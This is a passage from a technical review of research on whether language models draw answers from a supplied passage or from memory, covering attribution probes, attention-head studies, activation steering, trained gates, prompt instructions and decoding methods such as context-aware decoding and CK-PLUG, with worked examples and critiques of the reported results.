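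The drop to 72.4% suggests that repetition affects the linear probe too. The correct verdict in this test is also unclear. Seeing "Henry III" in an article about coins might help a model produce the name when asked about Evesham, in which case the passage did contribute. Brink and colleagues also say they did not verify that the decoy passages were irrelevant.

The last row of the table matters most for everyday use. Removing a passage that agrees with memory can't show whether the model used it, and a probe might fill this gap. But the 87.1% is the probe's own verdict, with no independent label to check it against. One possible check would be to replace the name in the passage with another and see whether the answer changes with it. If the answer stays the same in most of the cases classified as context, the verdicts are doubtful. (The check isn't perfect, because the replacement creates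 a conflict that the original prompt didn't have.)

### Labels that come from conflicts

Tighidet and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier probe on knowledge conflicts. As Brink and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained a statement that contradicted the model's memory, followed by a question about the same fact. Examples were labeled "context" if the model repeated the planted answer and "memory" if it gave its remembered answer. Tighidet and colleagues ignored all other answers.

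These labels are probably accurate. If a model strongly favours 1932 for the bridge but answers 1937 after reading a passage that gives 1937, it almost certainly took the date from the passage. But each label also records how a conflict was resolved, and models tend to keep firm memories when a passage contradicts them. A probe could therefore learn to detect firm memories instead of the source used. When passage and memory agree, such a probe would attribute the answer to memory for a famous bridge and to context for an obscure one, whichever source the model had used. Brink and colleagues therefore object that conflict-based labels mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolved a disagreement. Real searches also return few conflicts, so a probe trained only on conflicts would mostly be used on cases unlike its training examples.

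AttriWiki has a similar problem, because its memory examples all involve names the model could recall and its context examples all involve names it couldn't. Testing the AttriWiki probe on conflict questions helps address this, because every prompt there contains an answer. A probe that only checked whether the prompt contained an answer would always predict context, and its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.5. The AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, depending on the model, so it had evidently learned more than whether an answer was available. But these scores are well below the 0.90 and above that it reached on its own dataset, and part of its success on the conflict questions could still come from detecting when the model firmly remembers an answer.

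The Tighidet probe scored 0.64 to 0.76 on the same questions. Brink and colleagues take this as a sign that training without conflicts is preferable to training with them. The comparison can't establish that, because the probes differ in layers and token position as well as training data. The Tighidet probe used a single layer and the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, while the AttriWiki probe used all layers and the first token of the answer. By then the model has begun to commit to an answer, and that token may already match a word in the passage. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe at the same token on both datasets.

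The AttriWiki probe also did worse than its average on questions about companies and their products, scoring 0.37 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. Brink and colleagues argue that this failure is predictable because AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns which product. A developer whose assistant answers questions about products would still need new data to train the probe.

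Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether memory and context disagree, as in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. This differs from detecting which source the model uses, because a hidden state can reflect a conflict over the bridge's date whether the model answers 1932 or 1937.

### Attention heads for context and for memory

A probe can show that hidden states differ without showing what causes the difference. Much of the research on the cause concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another, as when a model copies 1937 from a passage into its answer. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 in total.

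Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that serve one source in particular. They used a method that starts from the model's score for an answer and divides the credit backwards through the network, so that each head $h$ receives a relevance $R^h$. They then compared questions with a false passage, where the model gave the passage's answer, to questions without a passage, where it gave the right answer from memory:

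$$D_h=\mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\big[R^h(\text{false answer})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\big[R^h(\text{right answer})\big]$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ were labeled "in-context" heads, and the 100 with the lowest were labeled "parametric" heads. The relevance scores count only positive contributions, so they would leave out the effect of a head that made 1932 less likely instead of making 1937 more likely.

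Kahardipraja and colleagues tested whether these heads mattered by switching them off. In Llama, switching off just 20 heads from the set expected to matter cut performance by 14–64%, depending on the dataset and the kind of passage, while switching off random heads had hardly any effect. The heads had been selected on one dataset but also mattered on another. When the passage was false, switching off parametric heads made the model give the passage's answer slightly more often, as one would expect if those heads had been supporting the remembered answer.

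But removing in-context heads also hurt answers to questions without any passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads into those that mostly process the question and those that retrieve the answer from the text. When they inserted the outputs of the question-processing heads into a prompt that contained a biography but no question, the models answered the missing question in 88–95% of cases, compared with 8–18% for random heads. So a drop in performance after removing in-context heads doesn't by itself show that the model had been using the passage, because it may no longer be processing the question properly.

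They also intervened on the other groups. When they increased the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title hidden in an unrelated biography, the models copied the title in 87–97% of cases, against 4–16% for random heads. When they inserted the outputs of parametric heads from a prompt about one person into a question about someone else, Mistral gave the first person's details in 44% of cases, against 13% for random heads, and Gemma 2 did so in 35%, against 7%. These interventions show that the heads can carry an answer, but they are weaker evidence about which heads carry it in ordinary use.

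Kahardipraja and colleagues built their own probe from the retrieval heads. It measures how strongly each head promotes the token the model is about to write, and combines these measurements with learned weights. On questions with false passages, the probe separated context answers from memory answers with an area under the curve of 94–98%. This figure is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen context case a higher context score than a randomly chosen memory case. The same heads correctly located the copied token in the passage 84–97% of the time.

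This probe has an advantage over AttriWiki's because it reads components that changed the answer when the researchers altered them. But its training data again consist of conflicts, and it detects copying, so it might miss an answer that the model infers from the passage. For example, if a passage says that the bridge opened five years after 1932, the answer 1937 depends on the passage even though the passage never states that year.

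### Separate routes or shared ones?

In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced individual names through the network. An ordinary probe can detect only the property it was trained on, so they built one that takes a marked name as input and estimates whether a hidden state contains information about it. They found that mostly different heads carry contextual and parametric knowledge between tokens. Conflicting knowledge stayed detectable across the layers. When the sources agreed, their contributions added up gradually, and the total determined how much they influenced the output.

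In the bridge example, traces of both 1932 and 1937 can therefore be present in the hidden states while the model prints 1937. Brink and colleagues see this as a reason to expect probes to work, because two signals that both survive can be compared. But detecting the memory of 1932 doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports a less clean separation, with highly influential heads contributing to memory and context at the same time. The paper also analyses a simplified model mathematically and shows that standard training encourages such heads to form.

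The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ranking 1,024 heads and taking 100 from each end will always produce two separate groups, even if most of the heads in between serve both sources. Zhao and colleagues traced how information moves between tokens, while Li, Chen and Tong studied what heads contribute to the answer, and a model could be specialized in one respect and mixed in the other. The disagreement matters a great deal to a developer who wants to switch off "memory heads", because switching off a shared head would also remove some of the information the model draws from the context, but it matters little for a probe that reads a whole hidden state, where the heads' outputs are already added together.

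Attention heads may not fully explain where an answer comes from. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which earlier research treated as the main store of facts. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the neurons they examined there without changing a model's predictions much, and suggests that attention may store more knowledge than people had assumed. Kahardipraja and colleagues studied only heads and leave open how heads and feed-forward parts work together.

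### Readable, but is it used?

Brink and colleagues read hidden states but did not alter them, so their probe could be detecting a by-product of the source choice that plays no part in causing it. That may be acceptable for a monitor, as long as the by-product reliably accompanies the choice on the questions users ask. Control requires a signal that affects the choice, and a readable signal may not. Shih and colleagues found an authority direction that was almost perfectly readable but had little effect when they intervened on it at a single layer. Brink and colleagues cite other researchers' attempts to steer models along a knowledge-source direction, which would directly test whether that direction affects the choice.

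The researchers gave models some questions that needed memory, paired with an unrelated passage, and others that needed the passage. When the probe classified the source as context on a question that needed memory, errors were up to about 70% more frequent than when the classification matched the source needed. When it classified the source as memory on a question that needed the passage, the increase was only about 30%.

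If the probe's verdicts were right, both increases in the error rate should probably be larger. Suppose 20% of the answers are wrong when the verdict is memory, as it should be. A 70% increase brings this to 34%, so 66% of the answers attributed to an unrelated passage are still correct, though such a passage could hardly have supplied them. The starting error rate would have to be about 59% for nearly all of these answers to be wrong. The problem is worse in the opposite case, where the verdict is memory but should be the passage. The models had failed to recall these facts without the passage, so answers that really came from memory should almost always be wrong. Many of the mismatches therefore seem to be the probe's mistakes rather than the language model's. The transfer test treats them that way, since it counts a verdict of memory on a SQuAD question as a failure of the probe.

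### Answers with more than one source

AttriWiki's examples have one source each, but many real answers combine sources. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) examined longer responses from nine models and classified about 70% of their content as contextual and 30% as parametric when the prompt contained a lot of context. Labeling such a response as simply contextual would ignore the parametric part. Short answers can be mixed too. If someone asks how old the mayor was when he opened the bridge, the passage may give the mayor's name and the year of the opening, while his year of birth comes from the model's memory.

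*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) included such complementary cases in its benchmark. Models tended to suppress their own knowledge even on these questions, which required both sources. If a probe classified a wrong answer about the mayor's age as coming from context, it might be right about the source, and the result would show the developer that the model had not used its own knowledge.

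Even when memory does contribute, $p$ is the probe's confidence in one of two labels, not the proportion contributed by each source. The probe's training examples included no mixtures, so training didn't establish what it should output for one. A value of 0.5 could mean that both sources contributed strongly, that neither did, or that the question is unlike anything in the training data.

In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025), Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein use separate directions for memory and context instead of a single scale between them, so both contributions can be high when the sources support each other. They also found that the pattern associated with written step-by-step reasoning lies close to the context direction. That makes sense, because a model's own reasoning becomes part of the text it continues. But if a model recalls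 1932 while reasoning and then copies it into the answer, a probe at the answer may indicate context even though the date came from memory. To trace the date to memory, a developer would have to run the probe where it first appears.

Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when an answer has no clear name to examine, and they propose combining readings across a whole sequence of tokens. They describe attribution as one diagnostic among several rather than a complete error detector. Before anyone builds the probe into a chatbot, they want people to check its classifications independently of the automatic labels and to find out whether users can act on them.

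## Can a developer set the balance inside the network?

A developer who can record hidden states can also change them while the model answers. The most common method is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the hidden state.

To make the vector, the developer runs the model on two sets of prompts, for example one set that it answers from memory and another that it answers from a passage. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the hidden states in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

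$$v=\bar h_{\text{memory}}-\bar h_{\text{context}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

On a new question, $h'$ replaces the hidden state $h$, while the model's weights stay the same. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the change. A positive value pushes the model towards its memory, a negative value pushes it towards the context, and zero has no effect.

Suppose the averages are $(3,1)$ for memory and $(1,2)$ for context. Then $v=(2,-1)$, and with $\alpha=1$ a hidden state of $(-1,2)$ becomes $(1,1)$. A probe with $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=-0.5$ would now give a probability of 82% for memory instead of 27%. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone and would occur even if the assistant still said that the bridge opened in 1937, so steering has worked only if the answer changes.

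### A switch with two positions

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single place in the network that decides whether the model uses the context or its own knowledge. To find it, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in which source the model was told to use. Both prompts contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it. One told the model to ignore the context, and the other told it to use only the context. A pair counted as solved only if the model answered Paris to the first and London to the second. After further training on 2,048 examples, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B solved 85–95% of the pairs.

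To find the important layers, the researchers ran both prompts of a pair and copied the output of the attention heads at the last token from one run into the other. They added layers until the answer flipped. In Llama, copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip it. The context's answer became probable only after layer 24, which suggests that the copied activity carried the instruction and that later layers retrieved the corresponding answer.

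Minder and colleagues then looked for one direction, $u$, in the hidden state after layer 16. They swapped only the part of the hidden state that lies along $u$ between the two runs, left the rest unchanged, and trained $u$ until the swap reversed the answer. This training selects a direction for its effect on the answer, whereas a difference between averages captures anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts.

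To use the direction as a control, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the part along $u$ to a fixed value $c$:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

In Llama, $c=6$ selected the context and $c=-6$ selected memory. The formula replaces the old value instead of adding to it, so every hidden state ends up at the same point along $u$ for a given $c$.

With this control and no instruction, the specially trained Llama solved 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The ordinary Llama assistant, which had no training on the task, solved 73% with the same direction, far more than it did with written instructions. This is good evidence that the extra training used a direction the model already had. However, the direction had little effect in a base model (one that had not been turned into an assistant) that had received its own training on the task. A base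 model without that training solved no pairs unless the prompt included worked examples.

Minder and colleagues also read the value along $u$ instead of setting it. The better a version of Llama did on the task, the further apart its values were under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908 for Llama and above 0.87 for the other two model families. These figures compare versions of a model that had explicit instructions, so they don't show how well the value would identify the source of one answer when nobody has told the model which source to use. A developer would want to know that about the bridge.

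The control was also more reliable at making models copy an answer stated in the prompt than at making them work one out from the context. In an arithmetic version of the task, for example, the context might state that 5 = 9 and the question might ask for (5+1)/2. The model then has to calculate (9+1)/2 to get the context's answer, 5.

The reported results come from two settings per model, one for each source, so this direction is used as a switch, although the title calls it a knob. These results don't establish whether the settings in between do anything useful.

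### Why copying takes a smaller push

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a steering vector from two kinds of short text, both containing a false answer to a question. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), the relevant text claims that it is in the Americas, while the irrelevant text might say that the Americas have become a popular source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average hidden state for irrelevant texts minus the average for relevant ones, calculated from 7,642 examples across 27 kinds of fact. The subtraction should cancel out the effect of the false answer merely being present.

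A positive coefficient should make the model treat a relevant text as irrelevant and answer from memory. A negative one should make it copy from a text it would otherwise ignore. The researchers tested three small models on PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets of factual questions, and settled on +30 for recall and −3 for copying. These are the highest success rates at any layer:

| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
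|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 42% or 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 73% or 74% | 74% | 46% or 54% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

Where the table has two values, Farahani and colleagues give one in their main text and the other in a figure caption. The biggest discrepancy is for Gemma2-2B's recall on EntityQuestions, which is 42% in the main text and 53% in the caption, and the paper doesn't make clear which is right. Even the lower figure is a large change, because before steering, the models almost never gave the true answer when given a passage that plainly stated the false one.

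The paper's main conclusion is that copying is easier to induce than recall, even though the success rates for recall are higher in every row. Copying is easier in that it needed a coefficient of 3 instead of 30 and barely affected fluency. It also worked whether the researchers changed the hidden states at the false answer, at the subject of the question or at the last token. Inducing recall worked only at the false answer, and it sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which goes up when writing becomes garbled.

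Measurements of attention in Gemma2-2B suggest why. When the researchers steered towards recall at the false answer in the prompt, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject of the question, and the true answer became more probable than the false one. Steering at the last token made the model copy less but came too late to bring back the true answer. So recall takes two steps. In the bridge example, the network has to stop 1937 from reaching the answer and also produce 1932, which appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas copying only requires it to pass on a date that is already there.

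The tenfold difference in coefficients is only approximate. Farahani and colleagues tried only 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction, so the smallest coefficient that restores recall could be well below 30. Their prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and to use their own knowledge otherwise. That instruction already inclines a model to copy, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may have affected the result.

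With the coefficient at +100 or −100, the models' writing became incoherent, but the scores for matching the intended answer often stayed high. A developer who tuned the coefficient on those scores alone could choose a setting at which the assistant gives the right year in otherwise nonsensical text.

A bigger practical obstacle to restoring recall this way is that the developer has to apply the push at the false answer, and so must already know which words in the passage those are. A developer who knew that could delete the words instead.

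### One direction for several kinds of conflict

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, avoid this obstacle by changing only the last token of the question. Their vector is the average hidden state for questions alone minus the average for the same questions after a false passage. They used questions that a model answered correctly in several phrasings but got wrong when the passage was added. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, which was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B.

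Their main test used NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions whose passages contain a substituted answer. The table gives the share of replies that contained only the intended answer, first without steering and then with it:

| Model | Steering towards memory | Steering towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
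| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

The control clearly works in both directions. But three of the four models moved further towards memory than towards the context, so the advantage of copying in the smaller models isn't a general rule about how far steering can move answers. Steering at the last token also restored recall here, but failed to do so in Gemma2-2B. The two studies used different models, prompts and vectors, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast.

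Lou and colleagues compared their direction with a control they call a random split, presumably the difference between two groups of prompts chosen at random. Steering with the control at the same coefficient changed the rates by at most about 1.5 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averages of two random groups are nearly identical. Unless the researchers rescaled the control vector to the length of the real one, it changed the model's activations much less. A random direction of equal length would be a stricter test.

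The direction comes from comparing prompts with and without a passage, so it might mostly represent the presence of any text before the question. Lou and colleagues tested this with a second, more informative control, building other vectors from passages that agreed with the right answer or had nothing to do with it. The vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. On four datasets, the vector built with irrelevant passages produced between 48% and 82% of the gain in memory answers that the conflict vector produced. It did worse at steering towards the context, and on one dataset it lowered the rate of answers from the context. The researchers conclude that the conflict vector captures more than sensitivity to context, and the results support that. The results also suggest that a good part of the push towards memory comes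 from making the model treat the prompt as if it contained no passage, in which case steering towards memory would suppress correct passages too.

It is also unclear whether this is the direction that Minder and colleagues found. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, but Minder and colleagues intervened after layer 16 and the other group at layer 10. Steering at layer 10 might work by changing the value along Minder's direction at layer 16. This would be easy to check by measuring that value while steering at layer 10.

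### Smooth on average

When Lou and colleagues raised the coefficient in small steps, the share of answers from memory rose smoothly and the share from context fell. They warn that this doesn't mean the answer to each question changes smoothly. It might not, because the models always wrote the most probable next token, so the year in an answer stays the same until the coefficient is large enough to make another year more probable.

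The same setting can therefore flip the answer to one question but not to another where the passage's answer has a bigger lead. Even if each answer flips abruptly, the average over thousands of questions is a smooth curve, because the answers flip at different settings.

At intermediate settings, models sometimes mentioned both answers. One question was how many episodes season 4 of *The Flash* has, and the passage gave 360. Llama answered 23 at first, wrote at an intermediate setting that the correct answer should be 23 and not 360, and answered 360 at a stronger setting. The intermediate reply may be the best for a user because it reveals the conflict, but an intermediate setting is not guaranteed to produce such a reply.

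The control failed on some questions. When a passage placed George V Coast in Africa, pushing the model towards memory never brought back Antarctica, even at +3. When another passage suggested Kentucky as the country that borders Belarus and Romania, a weak push towards the context made the model mention Kentucky, but stronger pushes returned it to Ukraine. A model pushed towards memory was also asked when the military last drafted anyone. Instead of giving the remembered answer, 1973, it wrote about the Vietnam War ending in 1975, a date that matched neither its memory nor the passage.

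The averages can also look better than they are if steering spoils some of the replies. In a sensitivity test on Llama, Lou and colleagues list the number of valid replies next to each success rate. At some settings, the rates are so high and the valid replies so few that the percentages can only refer to the valid ones. The last column below counts every missing reply as a failure:

| Dataset | Memory answers, unsteered | Steered, valid replies only | Steered, all prompts |
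|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| MacNoise | 46.7% | 72.4% | 51.8% |
| MemoTrap | 67.0% | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| CounterFact | 36.1% | 48.1% | 34.9% |

ParaConflict contains invented factual conflicts in fluent prose, MacNoise has passages with altered answers, CounterFact has edited facts, and MemoTrap asks for an unusual ending to a familiar saying. After the recount, the gain on ParaConflict remains, but most of the gain on MacNoise disappears, and steering slightly reduces the number of memory answers on CounterFact and MemoTrap. The recount may understate the effect of steering if some replies are missing for other reasons, but the number of remaining replies falls steeply as the coefficient grows. On MacNoise, 749 of 1,047 replies remain at a coefficient of 1.6, and 159 remain at 2.0.

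### Does a setting mean the same thing elsewhere?

The right setting differs between models. To select memory, Minder and colleagues set the value along $u$ to −6 in Llama, +5 in Mistral and −100 in Gemma. To select the context, they set it to +6, −5 and +150 respectively. The sign is arbitrary, because $u$ and $-u$ describe the same line. The sizes probably differ because each model's hidden states are on a different scale. A developer who switches models has to find the direction again and recalibrate the value.

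The evidence is mixed on whether a direction learned from one dataset works on others within the same model. Lou and colleagues took the direction they had learned from NQ-Swap and applied it in Llama to the four other datasets. All eight results changed as intended, by between 0.7 points (context answers on CounterFact) and 68 points (memory answers on ParaConflict). They say they set the coefficients using NQ-Swap alone, but their sensitivity test lists coefficients of 1.6 for two of the datasets, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact, which suggests that one setting may not have been enough.

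The same steering setting also produces fewer answers from memory when the prompt contains more evidence. As Lou and colleagues increased the evidence from 1 to 8 on their scale, the share of memory answers under steering fell from 56.8% to 47.9%. Without steering it fell further, from 33.7% to 17.1%. Steering therefore still helped, but a developer couldn't promise that a given setting would produce, say, 60% memory answers.

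Transfer to more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. Steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a benchmark of retrieved passages. But RGB's passages are deliberately false, and the scoring rewards a model for repeating them. One of the improvements is a model that changes GPT-3's release date from June 2020 to June 2010. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web passages, Llama's score rose by only 2 points, from 23.7% to 25.8%. (The examples in the appendix also have positive coefficients, which the paper elsewhere defines as pushing towards memory. Anyone who reuses the method should check the sign first.)

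In everyday use, the effect of these pushes matters most when the sources don't conflict. Lou and colleagues applied the same pushes to questions that the model had answered correctly, without a conflicting passage. The push towards memory made 2% to 19% of the answers wrong, depending on the dataset, and the push towards the context made 8% to 14% wrong. If one passage in fifty contradicts something the model has right, a permanent push towards memory can correct at most 2% of all answers, which is no more than the smallest loss in these tests. The loss might be smaller when the prompt contains a correct passage that supports the answer. Even so, a developer would do better to apply the push only when a probe or another test detects a conflict than to leave it on all the time.

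The dial also doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Pushing the model towards its memory made more answers correct in these datasets because the researchers had kept only questions that it answered correctly unaided. On a question where the model remembers the wrong year and the passage gives the right one, the same push would favour the wrong answer.

### Letting the network set its own balance

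One response to these problems is to let the setting vary from question to question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, add a small gate to every feed-forward layer to control how much the model's stored facts contribute. As the model writes each token, the gate at layer $\ell$ computes a number from the current hidden state and multiplies the layer's contribution by it:

$$\alpha_\ell=2\,\sigma(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell),\qquad h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+\alpha_\ell\,\text{FFN}_\ell(h_\ell)$$

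The second formula leaves out a step that rescales the hidden state. A gate of 1 leaves the layer's contribution unchanged, a gate near 0 almost removes it, and a gate near 2 roughly doubles it. All gates start at 1, and the researchers then train them by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a rule scores them on their format and how well they match a reference answer, and training adjusts the gates to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model's own weights don't change, and the gates add at most about 0.01% to the number of parameters.

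On six question-answering datasets with retrieved passages, SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score, measured by word overlap with the right answer, from 56.0 to 67.0. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 75.1 to 75.9. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SPARK lowered the smaller model's score by 1.2 points, whereas retraining all its weights lowered it by 5.1.

Li and colleagues also trained gates that could not respond to the question, so each layer had one fixed setting. This is the closest any of these studies comes to directly comparing fixed and variable settings. On the three datasets used for this comparison, the smaller model averaged 59.9 with no gates, 60.2 with fixed gates and 69.1 with variable gates, so almost all of the benefit depended on changing the setting from one input to the next.

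But not all of that benefit comes from choosing a source. Rewarding only the format of the answers still raised the average to 65.2, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. A model that learns to state its answer more briefly scores better on word overlap whichever source it uses. The comparison with fixed gates therefore partly reflects how well each model learned the format.

It is also unclear how closely SPARK's gates correspond to memory, because feed-forward layers do more than store facts. Minder and colleagues found that these layers had little direct influence at the last token on which source the model used. When they copied every feed-forward layer's output at that position from one run to another, the other run's remembered answer reached an average probability of at most 54%. Copying the attention outputs of just seven layers raised it to 86%. The gates may affect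 the answer in other ways, such as by changing how the model processes the question.

SPARK has no setting that lets a developer adjust the balance. The training reward determines how the gates behave, so a developer who wanted an assistant to rely more on its documents would have to retrain the gates. The gate values are easy to log. A gate of 0.7 at layer 20 shows that the layer contributed less than usual to a token, but a developer would need further tests to tell whether that is why the assistant printed 1937.

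## Can the balance be set while the answer is being written?

A developer can also influence the answer without changing the hidden states, either through the wording of the prompt or by adjusting the scores the model uses to pick each token as it writes.

### Telling the model which source to use

The simplest control is an instruction. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three. The first restricted the model to the supplied information, even if it was incorrect, and required the reply "I don't know" if none of it was relevant. The second gave the documents priority but let the model fall back on its memory. The third gave priority to memory wherever the model was certain. Two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models answered each question under all three instructions, with passages that agreed with their own knowledge,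 contradicted it, or were about something else.

None of the four models reached 50% on the study's overall score, and the smaller Llama model sometimes scored close to zero. But this score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all nine combinations of instruction and passage. A model that was right 92% of the time in each combination, with unrelated errors, would score only 47%.

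On HotpotQA, whose questions need several pieces of evidence, the documents-only instruction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy with contradicting passages by nearly 20 points, compared with the instructions that also allowed memory. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by up to 10 points. The instruction could also make models too cautious. In a sample of questions that came with a correct passage but that a model got wrong only under this instruction, the model had replied "I don't know" to 52–98%, depending on the model and dataset.

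Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave five open models false passages and told them either to answer strictly from the context or to treat it as possibly misleading and give the factually correct answer. On average across the models and three datasets, they gave the passage's answer 81% of the time under the first instruction, but the correct answer only 26% of the time under the second. Missing knowledge explains only part of the low accuracy under the second instruction. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of NQ-Swap questions correctly without a passage, but only 42% with a false passage and that instruction.

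So these models are much more likely to follow a passage when told to than to resist one when told to. FutureBench's warning prompt worked far better, but it was tested on different models with a different measure. A developer using a smaller open model probably needs more than a sentence in the prompt to make the model resist a passage.

### Amplifying the passage

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A developer who runs the model can change the scores before it picks a token. Shi and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, context-aware decoding (CAD), in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024). It runs the model with and without the passage and combines the two scores for each token:

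$$s_{\text{final}}=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,s_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose the assistant is about to write the bridge's opening year, and treat each year as one token:

| Score | 1932 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Without the passage | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Combined, α = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 |

For 1937, the sum is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0. For 1932, it is 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25. The unmodified assistant would have answered 1932, and with CAD it answers 1937.

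Differences between these scores are log-odds. 1937 trails by 3.0 without the passage and by 0.5 with it, so the passage shifts the log-odds by 2.5 toward 1937. CAD multiplies this shift by 1 + α. At α = 0.5 the shift becomes 3.75, and 1937 leads by 0.75. Any α above 0.2 would flip the answer.

This calculation is the same whether or not the passage is right. CAD helps the model use new information when its memory is outdated, but if 1937 is a misprint, CAD replaces the correct answer the model would have given with a wrong one.

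CAD can also spoil the writing, because the subtraction raises the scores of tokens that are very improbable without the passage, even if they're still improbable with it. Suppose a stray word fragment scores −5 with the passage and −12 without it. At α = 1.5, its combined score is 2.5 × (−5) + 1.5 × 12 = 5.5, which is higher than the 5.0 for "1937". Most tokens in a reply, such as "the" and "opened", need no adjustment, so later methods try to intervene only where the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge.

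### CK-PLUG: one dial for selected tokens

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parameters vs. Context*, decides at each token whether the passage seems to conflict with the model's memory. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Confidence Gain is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. A negative value means the passage made the model less certain, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict.

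In the original bridge example, the passage raises the probability of 1937 from 0.05 to 0.70, and entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.08. Confidence Gain is therefore about −0.19, so CK-PLUG would flag the token.

But suppose the passage is more persuasive and the probabilities become 0.02 for 1932, 0.97 for 1937 and 0.01 for any other year. Entropy then falls to 0.22 and Confidence Gain is +0.66. CK-PLUG detects no conflict even though the model has changed its answer, because entropy measures only how certain the model is, not which answer it favors. CK-PLUG could therefore miss many conflicts in models that almost always adopt a single false sentence, as Jeripity Venkata found recent commercial models do, if they adopt it confidently.

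For each flagged token $x$, CK-PLUG computes a new score:

$$\alpha\log p(x\mid q)+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p(x\mid q,c)}{p(x\mid q)}$$

The first term is a token's score from memory, and the second is how much the passage changes that score. Only the first term counts at α = 1, and only the second at α = 0. At α = 0.5 the two terms in $p(x\mid q)$ cancel, leaving half of $\log p(x\mid q,c)$, which ranks the tokens as the unmodified model would. With the scores from the CAD example, 1937's lead over 1932 is −3.0α + 2.5(1 − α), so a flagged answer would switch from 1937 to 1932 as α rises past about 0.45.

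Bi and colleagues tested the dial on real search questions whose passages contained a substituted false answer. They measured how often replies matched the remembered answer and how often they matched the passage's answer, then divided the first rate by the sum of the two:

| Model | Unmodified | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 12.3% | 41.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 9.9% | 42.1% | 71.9% |
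| Mistral-7B | 55.9% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 63.2% |

Adjusting α can shift the balance in either direction in all four models. The paper's abstract gives 42.1% as the baseline for Llama-3-8B, but its results list that figure under α = 0.5. Between the extreme settings, the share of remembered answers rose roughly linearly with α, although the rise slowed above 0.5 in Qwen2.5. This trend is again an average, and individual answers can switch between remembered and retrieved at different values of α.

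At α = 1, Llama-3-8B still gave the passage's answer on 22.5% of the questions. Flagged tokens come from memory alone at this setting, so Confidence Gain probably missed the conflict in many of these cases.

Adjusting only selected tokens prevents a lot of the damage that CK-PLUG does when it adjusts every token. At α = 0, 74.8% of Llama-2-7B's replies contained either the remembered answer or the passage's answer when only selected tokens were adjusted, compared with 30.7% when every token was. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 82.4% and 53.8%.

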